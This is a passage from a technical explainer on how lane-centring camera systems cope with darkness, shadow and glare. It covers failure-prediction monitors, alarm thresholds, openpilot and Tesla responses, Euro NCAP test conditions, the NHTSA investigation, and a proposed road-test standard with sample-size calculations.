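2. The software computes the reconstruction error, which is the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels. Images unlike the training images usually have larger errors.
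3. It fits a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive values, to the errors from normal drives. The threshold is the value that a chosen share of normal errors would exceed.
4. During driving, it averages the error over the last few frames and raises an alarm if the average is above the threshold.

In one of their examples, the fitted curve has a mean of 0.038, and 1% of normal errors would exceed a threshold of 0.065.

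Stocco and colleagues tested SelfOracle in the Udacity driving simulator with three networks that steered directly from images, on three tracks, at up to 48 km/h. The test conditions were a 60-second day-night lighting cycle, rain, snow, fog, and the cycle combined with each kind of weather. A failure was a collision or a departure from the road. An alarm counted as a prediction only if it came within a window of about three seconds that ended more than four seconds before the failure. The table shows the results for one of the best autoencoders. The false-alarm rates are calculated only over windows that were not followed by a failure.

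| Chosen false-alarm rate | Failures predicted | False alarms in changed conditions | False alarms in normal conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% (405 of 526) | 11.9% | 4.6% |
| 1% | 56% (294 of 526) | 5.2% | 0.2% |

The paper's introduction lists a 1% false-alarm rate alongside the 77%, but the detailed results list 4.6%. An hour contains 1,200 three-second windows, so a 4.6% rate means about 55 false alarms an hour in normal conditions, and a 0.2% rate means about two.

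Predictions made six seconds before a failure were only slightly worse. Stocco and colleagues warn that this may be because conditions on their tracks worsened gradually, so an early alarm could reflect the general conditions rather than the coming failure. The results also combine darkness with bad weather.

SelfOracle would probably miss a narrow shadow because it averages the reconstruction error over the whole image. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the shadow covers 1% of the image. Even the largest possible error at every shadowed pixel would add only 0.01 to the average, while the threshold in the example is 0.027 above the mean. Darkness changes almost every pixel, so it triggers the alarm easily, even if the lane-perception network handles night well. To avoid needless alarms, the autoencoder should train on the same night images as the network.

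### Newer monitors

An ensemble is a set of networks trained separately for the same task, and the spread of their outputs indicates how uncertain they are. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compares ensembles with SelfOracle in the same simulator. The table shows the results three seconds before a failure. The first set of drives includes the day-night cycle, both alone and with bad weather, while the second has milder weather without strong changes in brightness.

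| Monitor | Strong changes: failures predicted | Precision | Milder weather: failures predicted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle | 89% | 70% | 62% | 33% |
| Ensemble of 5 | 100% | 43% | 70% | 72% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100% | 100% | 70% | 72% |

The method suits direct estimators because it needs only numerical outputs. Five networks took 2.5 milliseconds per image, but they were tiny, and five modern lane detectors would take far longer. The tiny networks had trained only on sunny images, so their training data contained nothing like dark images. Networks trained on the same real images might all detect the same false line.

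In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) tested monitors on LaneSegNet, a network that maps the surrounding lanes from seven cameras. They counted a frame as a failure if the detected lanes were on average more than 0.5 metres from the true ones. They evaluated the monitors by AUROC, the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen failed frame a higher risk score than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing scores 0.5.

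| What the monitor examined | AUROC |
|---|---|
| How unusual the network's internal top-down view was | 0.729 |
| Internal features, with training on known failures | 0.780 |
| Detected lanes only, with training on known failures | 0.825 |
| Detected lanes and internal features, with training on known failures | 0.811 |

The best monitor used only the network's output, including the confidence, smoothness and consistency of width of the predicted lanes. A team can therefore start with the checks described above before building a monitor that uses the network's internal values.

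Even this monitor is too weak to be the only safeguard. It flagged a third of all frames, and the average error was 0.65 metres in those frames and 0.43 metres in the rest. When Advani and colleagues rejected the riskiest 40% of frames, 23% of the remaining frames were still failures. They also left out frames in which no detected lane matched a real one, and these may include many of the worst failures in the dark. They did not report results separately by lighting.

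### Setting the alarm threshold

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) argues that a good monitor makes the system safer without making it less available. This is difficult because failures are rare, so even a low false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than useful ones.

The following rates are assumptions for illustration, not measurements. Suppose a car drives in difficult light, and the monitor makes one decision every three seconds, or 1,200 an hour. The lane estimate fails seriously in one window out of 2,000, which is 0.6 failures an hour. Then

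needless alarms per hour = (1,200 − 0.6) · false-alarm rate
missed failures per hour = 0.6 · (1 − detection rate)

| Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Needless alarms per hour | Missed failures per hour | Share of alarms that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 5% | 60 | 0.06 | 0.9% |
| Medium | 80% | 1% | 12 | 0.12 | 3.8% |
| High | 55% | 0.1% | 1.2 | 0.27 | 22% |
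| Very high | 35% | 0.02% | 0.24 | 0.39 | 47% |

No single threshold is satisfactory here. At the medium setting, the driver gets a needless alarm every five minutes and will probably learn to ignore the alarms. At the high setting, the monitor misses almost half of the failures. The car can instead use a low threshold to trigger responses the driver barely notices, such as relying more on the remembered path, and a high threshold to trigger a warning.

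To measure the monitor's false-alarm and detection rates, the team should run it on validation drives and count results separately for each lighting subset. If the monitor raises no false alarm in 3,000 independent good windows, the true false-alarm rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. Measuring the detection rate takes much longer. At 0.6 failures an hour, collecting 100 would take about 167 hours of driving, so the team will also need failures from replayed logs and simulation.

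### How long each response stays safe

If the disturbance is short, the car can ignore the new estimate and hold its last path. *Camera Agnostic Two-Head Network for Ego-Lane Inference* (2024), which identifies the lane the car is in, suggests a similar rule: when the output is too uncertain, assume that the car is still in the same lane. The exact position within the lane goes out of date faster. If the car holds a fixed curvature that differs from the road's by Δκ, and its heading is wrong by a small angle ψ (in radians), its sideways error after t seconds is about

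v·ψ·t + ½·Δκ·v²·t²

A car travelling at 90 km/h on a straight road, 0.85 metres from the line and with a heading error of half a degree, reaches the line after 3.9 seconds. If a bend with a radius of 500 metres begins just as the estimate fails, the car reaches the line after 1.2 seconds, even with a perfect heading. A remembered path that includes the bend helps only as far as the camera could see. At this speed, the car covers 60 metres of visible road in 2.4 seconds, but if the camera could see only 20 metres at night, the car covers that distance in 0.8 seconds.

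Slowing down gives the car more time. At 54 km/h, it takes 1.9 seconds to reach the line in the same bend. Braking gently from 90 to 54 km/h, at 2 m/s², takes five seconds and 100 metres. Slowing down therefore suits lasting conditions, such as an unlit road, but is too slow for a shadow already in view. The lower speed remains safe only while the camera can see far enough ahead and the traffic behind has room to react.

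Handing control back to the driver takes time too. Grewal and colleagues cite earlier work in their simulator that found three seconds was enough to avoid a failure at 48 km/h. Real drivers on faster roads may need longer, especially if they are inattentive. The car still has to steer during those seconds, and at 90 km/h a held path may stay usable for barely one second if a bend begins. The alarm should therefore come before the estimate fails wherever possible, for instance when a map shows a tunnel ahead.

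Refusing to engage lane centring has no time limit, because the driver is already steering. It suits conditions that the car can measure beforehand, such as a camera at its highest gain and longest shutter time. It does not help with a shadow that appears after the driver has switched lane centring on.

### What openpilot and Tesla do

*WIP*, a work-in-progress study of attacks on lane centring, describes how openpilot in 2021 used separate confidence scores for the left and right lane lines to plan its path. A simple rule of this kind computes the lane centre from each line and averages the two results, weighted by confidence. In the earlier shadow example, the false left line puts the centre 0.8 metres too far to the right, while the real right line puts it correctly. If both lines have a confidence of 0.9, the combined error is 0.4 metres. If the false line has a confidence of 0.3, the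 error falls to 0.2 metres. The rule therefore reduces the effect of faint lines that get low confidence, but it doesn't help when the network is confident in a false line.

Another response is to switch to a path predicted without lane lines when the lines are unclear. Dragonpilot, a modified version of openpilot, has an automatic setting that does this, which its developers describe in *什麼是無車道線模式?* ("What is laneless mode?").

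openpilot 0.11 uses lane lines only for display, so a drop in their confidence does not by itself change the steering. An earlier version had no specific alert for low lane confidence either. The nearest was an alert for when the network was very uncertain about the car's speed, which usually meant that it had trouble interpreting the scene. openpilot then told the driver to take control immediately and disengaged after about three seconds unless the problem cleared. It also refused to engage while the problem lasted. A shadow along the lane would probably not trigger this alert, because it hardly affects the estimate of speed.

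comma relies on the driver for the rest. Its *Limitations* page warns that shadows, unclear markings, bright light and tunnel entrances and exits can all impair lane centring. *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* requires that the driver can always retake control immediately, and that the car never changes course too quickly for the driver to react safely. But the *Limitations* page also says that low light can impair the camera system that checks whether the driver is paying attention. At night, both the lane estimate and the check on the driver may therefore be less reliable.

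Tesla tells Model 3 owners that the car displays a message if a camera is obstructed or blinded, and that self-driving features may then be unavailable. This warning could cover sun glare, but not a misleading shadow in clear view of the camera.

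## Testing finished cars on the road at night and in shadow

A road test runs the network in the actual car, with its camera, windscreen, headlights and steering, on real painted lane markings, whereas log replays and simulations test it inside a model of the car.

Dust, scratches and smears on the windscreen scatter light from the sun or oncoming headlights across the whole image. Suppose asphalt has a brightness of 10 and paint 40, so the paint is four times as bright as the asphalt. If scattered light adds 10 to both, the paint is only 2.5 times as bright.

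Headlight aim matters as much at night. A low-beam lamp 0.65 metres above the road, whose beam slopes down by 1%, lights the road up to 65 metres ahead. If the lamp points half a degree too low, the beam reaches only 35 metres.

The finished car also has its own steering delay and rules for switching off lane centring. A road test includes the effects of both, but the tester cannot set the height of the sun or repeat a shadow exactly, and every run takes time.

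### A Dutch field test by day and night

Reddy, Farah and colleagues (2020), in *Operational Design Domain Requirements for Improved Performance of Lane Assistance Systems*, tested two production cars in the province of North Holland in March 2019. The Volkswagen e-Golf could steer to keep its lane, while the Toyota Auris only warned of lane departures. Both cars drove two routes of about 600 kilometres, with as many sessions at night as by day. Cameras filmed the dashboards, which showed whether each car had detected both lane lines, one or neither. The analysis covers 99,500 observations at speeds above 60 km/h.

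Both cars detected both lines most of the time. A statistical model that combined the two cars and allowed for speed ranked the conditions as follows, from best to worst:

1. Rain by day
2. Unlit road at night, without rain
3. Cloudy day
4. Clear day
5. Street-lit road at night, without rain
6. Unlit road at night, in rain
7. Street-lit road at night, in rain

Darkness alone therefore did not make detection worse. The two rainy-night results are harder to interpret, because almost all the heavy rain fell at night and most of the daytime rain was light.

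Clear days ranked lower than cloudy ones, which is consistent with some harm from shadows or glare, but Reddy and colleagues did not record either. The daytime drives also started around 10 am, when the sun there is already 20 to 30 degrees above the horizon in March, so they missed the long shadows of early morning.

A dashboard shows that the car has detected a line but can't confirm that the line is in the right place. The e-Golf sometimes followed a strip of repaired road surface instead of the lane markings. It also mistook the edge between the road and the verge for a lane line and drove very close to the verge. A manual check found few cases where the display disagreed with the markings on the road, but it did not measure how accurately the cars placed the lines.

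The researchers measured the e-Golf's position in the lane during only one session, in daylight, so the test provides no evidence about how well the car steered at night. In that session, the car drove about 6 centimetres further left in left-hand bends than on straight roads, and about 6 centimetres further left in lanes no wider than 2.5 metres. A tester who compares a night drive on one road with a day drive on another could mistake such differences for an effect of the light.

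### Why lane paint can be easier to detect at night

Reddy and colleagues attribute the good results on unlit roads to the strong contrast between paint and road surface at night. Glass beads in the paint create this contrast by sending light back towards the headlights, a property that Burghardt, Mosböck and colleagues (2019) call retroreflectivity in *Horizontal road markings for human and machine vision*. The camera sits close to the headlights, so it receives much of the returning light, while the asphalt scatters light in all directions.

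In the second section's example, paint was four times as bright as asphalt by day. Suppose that the beads make it ten times as bright under headlights. If an asphalt pixel collects N photons, the difference between paint and asphalt is 9N and its noise is √(N + 10N), so

ratio = 9N / √(11N) ≈ 2.7·√N

By day the ratio was 1.3·√N. The beads double it, which makes up for a fourfold loss of light on the asphalt.

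Streetlights reduce this advantage because they light the road from above, and the beads return most of that light upwards, away from the camera. Suppose the headlights alone give asphalt a brightness of 1 and paint 10, and the streetlights add 4 to the asphalt and 16 to the paint. The paint is then only about five times as bright as the asphalt (26 to 5). This could explain why the Dutch cars did worse on street-lit roads than on unlit ones, although the lit roads may also have had more junctions and traffic. Rain removes more of the contrast (see the second section).

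The advantage also disappears as traffic wears the beads away. A tester should therefore measure the retroreflectivity of the markings along a night route, because a car that does well on new paint could still do poorly once the paint is worn.

Minnesota Transportation Research's *Pavement markings to support automated vehicles* (2025) describes tests of an aftermarket sensor and four cars with different levels of driver assistance. The camera systems adequately detected most markings. At night they did better with longer stripes and shorter gaps.

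The short range of headlights is a likely explanation. If the headlights light 40 metres of a line, the camera sees about 10 metres of paint with 3-metre stripes and 9-metre gaps, but 15 metres with 4.5-metre stripes and 7.5-metre gaps. The Minnesota researchers also observed the cars, with and without sun glare, on roads where the white markings had a black border or were followed by a black stripe. Black paint should help most on pale concrete, where white paint stands out least.

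These results differ greatly from those on CULane, where detectors score far lower at night than in normal scenes. The roads partly explain the difference, since CULane was recorded in Beijing, where streetlights and traffic are common, and the Dutch cars also did worse at night than by day on street-lit roads. CULane's night images also show different streets from its normal ones, whereas the Dutch cars drove the same routes by day and by night.

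The scoring also differs. CULane counts hidden and worn lines too, and it checks each detected line's position against a label, which a dashboard display does not do. The Dutch results are good evidence that a car can find well-reflecting paint in the dark, but they don't show that it locates the paint accurately enough to steer by.

### What official tests require about light

Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars, tests whether a car steers back when it drifts towards the edge of the road. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Lane Departure Collisions Protocol* (2026) sets these conditions for its standard tests:

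- The test takes place in even daylight of more than 2,000 lux.
- No strong shadows fall on the test area, apart from the test car's own.
- The car does not drive towards or away from the sun in direct sunlight.
- The road is dry, and the lane is 3.5 to 3.7 metres wide.

The protocol therefore excludes most of the difficult daytime light described in the second section. It also requires the laboratory to switch off lane centring, because the test concerns emergency steering. The car drifts sideways at 0.2 to 0.7 metres per second and passes if its tyre goes no more than 10 centimetres past the edge.

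Euro NCAP uses "robustness layers" for harder conditions, and two of them concern light. The night layer requires the system to work at 1 lux. A laboratory that checks this uses high beam, although drivers in traffic usually have to use low beam. The glare layer requires the system to remain available in low sun. No layer covers shadows. Each layer is worth 0.125 of the 5 points for the road-edge test, so a car that earns no credit for night or glare can still score 4.75.

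Laboratories do not routinely test either layer, though Euro NCAP can request a night test. Manufacturers instead submit evidence from their own driving, which under Euro NCAP's *Field Data Template* (2026) includes at least three video clips of 3 to 5 seconds for each claimed condition. They can also report how far they drove at night and how often the system detected relevant objects. The template defines these objects by their relevance to emergency braking, so the detection rate does not measure lane accuracy. Euro NCAP sets no minimum rate and accepts some loss of performance if the manufacturer can justify it. The template covers glare from oncoming headlights only for pedestrian detection, not for lane lines.

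Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) likewise includes oncoming headlights in pedestrian tests but does not specify lighting for lane-departure tests. Euro NCAP's *Testing at low ambient light conditions* (2025) describes a street-lighting set-up for night tests of frontal collisions in towns. A tester could use the same set-up to test lane centring on a closed track.

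Lane centring counts towards the star rating, and Euro NCAP also publishes a separate grade for assisted driving. Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026) allots up to 30 of that grade's 100 vehicle-assistance points to steering assistance. A car that scores less than half the points for driver monitoring, or for letting the driver share the steering, gets no driver-monitoring points in its star rating. In another test, the laboratory covers the camera completely, then half of its view, and checks whether lane centring switches off within two minutes. This is the closest of these tests to sudden blinding by glare, but even at 30 km/h a car would travel a kilometre in that time.

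If the manufacturer declares that covering the camera does not affect steering, the laboratory repeats the steering test to check. A car that did not stay in its lane in the original test can still pass the repeat at 80 km/h if it stays within 0.25 metres of its original path.

Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026) is part of the star rating and gives steering assistance 5 of its 40 points. It also requires a drive of at least 2,000 kilometres on public roads, with at least 10% of it (200 kilometres or more) after sunset. This drive measures how well the car recognises speed limits, but recording the car's position in the lane as well would produce much of the missing night evidence.

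United Nations regulations govern the approval of new cars rather than their ratings. Regulation 79 covers steering equipment, including lane-keeping assistance, and Regulation 171 covers newer systems that assist a supervising driver. Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, which lets the driver look away from the road for a time. According to TNO's *Scenario-based validation of ALKS key step towards automated driving* (2024), drivers may use automated lane keeping only on certain roads and within an operational design domain (the conditions the system is designed for) set by the manufacturer.

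If the system does not engage, a tester should check whether that domain includes darkness and low sun before treating this as a fault. The Euro NCAP conditions above cannot replace these regulations' requirements, so a manufacturer seeking approval has to check the light conditions in each regulation's test annex.

### The US investigation of Tesla

The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, is investigating crashes in poor visibility involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a system that steers, brakes and accelerates under the driver's supervision. The investigation began in October 2024 and initially covered four crashes and about 2.4 million cars, according to a reposted Xinhua news agency report, *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026).

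By July 2026, the investigation covered about 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, one of them fatal and another with an injury. It had reached the engineering analysis stage, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese report based on the US site Electrek. This stage is the last step before NHTSA closes an investigation or pursues a recall.

On 2 July, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information, due 12 August. One was for everything related to an internal document called "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA was also examining a 2024 change that turned the warning of a degraded system from red to yellow and removed its sound.

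Sun glare, fog or airborne dust had impaired the cameras in the nine crashes. The reports do not attribute any crash to a wrong lane position or mention shadows or ordinary darkness. The investigation is therefore evidence about the danger of poor visibility for a camera-based system, but not about errors in lane centring.

Xinhua also describes a separate investigation of traffic violations, covering 2.88 million Teslas and not limited to bad light. Some of those cars changed lanes into oncoming traffic, which is a dangerous choice of lane rather than an error in lateral offset.

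### A pass standard for lane centring

Official tests include no standard for lane centring in shadow or darkness, so the one described here is a proposal. A run is one drive through one stretch of road. The tester compares each run in bad light with a run on the same stretch in even daylight.

| Condition | Light and road |
|---|---|
| Even daylight, for comparison | Overcast, above 2,000 lux, dry |
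| Shadow along the lane | Clear sky, sun 5 to 20 degrees high, beside a guard rail, fence or wall |
| Shadow across the lane | Clear sky, with trees, posts or railings |
| Low sun | Sun ahead and less than 15 degrees high |
| Sudden change | Tunnel or wide bridge by day |
| Unlit night | Low beam, dry, no oncoming traffic |
| Street-lit night | Low beam, dry |
| Oncoming headlights | Unlit and dry, with traffic in the opposite lane |
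| Wet night | Street-lit, wet surface, no heavy rain |

The test stretches should include bends and both fresh and worn paint. *Infrastructure Assessment for ODD of LKS* describes a tool, developed from drives with two production cars, for finding places on a road network where lane keeping can fail. A tester should include such places, because success on easy roads is weak evidence of robustness.

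The shadow runs are the hardest to time. At 45 degrees north on an equinox, the sun is between 5 and 20 degrees high for almost an hour and a half in the morning and again in the evening. The tester can use formulas for the sun's position to calculate when a shadow will lie along each stretch of road.

A run fails if a tyre touches a lane line, if the car's offset differs by more than 0.25 metres from its offset at the same place in even daylight, or if the driver has to take over to prevent either. The 0.25-metre limit comes from Euro NCAP's blocked-camera test, so applying it to bad light is a judgement, not an established safety limit. The car in the earlier examples has 0.85 metres to spare, so its tyre is still 0.60 metres from the line when the car reaches the limit. At a sideways speed of half a metre per second, the test driver then has 1.2 seconds before the tyre reaches the line.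 An alarm in the car should sound at the limit, and the tester should try the hardest conditions on a closed road first.

If lane centring does not engage, or returns control to the driver in good time, the tester should record the run as unavailable, not as passed. Otherwise a car whose lane centring switched off in every shadow would get a perfect score.

**Measurement.** Euro NCAP requires equipment that measures sideways position to 3 centimetres and heading to 0.1 degrees, at least 100 times a second, which is also precise enough here. Reddy and colleagues used cameras above the front wheels and calculated

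lateral offset = (distance from left wheel to left line − distance from right wheel to right line) / 2

With 0.95 metres of space on its left and 0.75 metres on its right, the car is 0.10 metres to the right of the lane's centre. They recommend using instruments more precise than video cameras in future tests.

**Number of runs.** If the true probability of failure in a run is p, the probability of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

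p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. It is too high for small n, as the table shows.

| Runs without a failure | Exact upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

Euro NCAP's road-edge test has three randomly chosen runs in its standard range and two in its extended range. A car that passes all five could still have a true failure rate as high as 45% over such runs.

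A reasonable minimum is 60 runs in each condition, on 60 different stretches, with no failures. The eight difficult conditions require 480 runs, plus 60 in even daylight. The tester should report the upper bound on the failure rate for each condition separately. If all 480 runs succeed, the combined bound is 0.6%, but it applies only to that mixture of conditions.

Driving the same few stretches repeatedly provides less information. Suppose the area has only 12 suitable tunnels and bridges, and the car drives through each five times. If the correlation between runs at the same place is 0.5, the 60 runs are equivalent to 20 independent runs under the formula in the third section, and the bound rises to 14%.

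The tester must also decide in advance what happens after a failure. If one run fails, the tester needs about 95 runs in total to show a failure rate below 5%. But if the tester plans 60 runs and adds 35 only when one of them fails, a car with a true failure rate of 5% has a 7% chance of passing, rather than 5%. Changing the software after a failure resets the count to zero, because the earlier runs tested a different system.

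Even the full standard cannot show that failures are rare enough for everyday use. At a failure rate of 5%, a driver who meets 20 shadowed stretches a day could have a failure every day. To show a rate below one in 10,000, the tester would need 30,000 runs without a failure in that condition. Replays and simulations can supply that many runs, and the tester can use the road runs to check whether their results are credible. For each stretch, the tester should compare the offset predicted by the replay or simulation with the real car's offset. If the two often differ by more than about 10 centimetres, thousands of successful simulated runs are weak evidence that the real car would stay within a limit of 0.25 metres.
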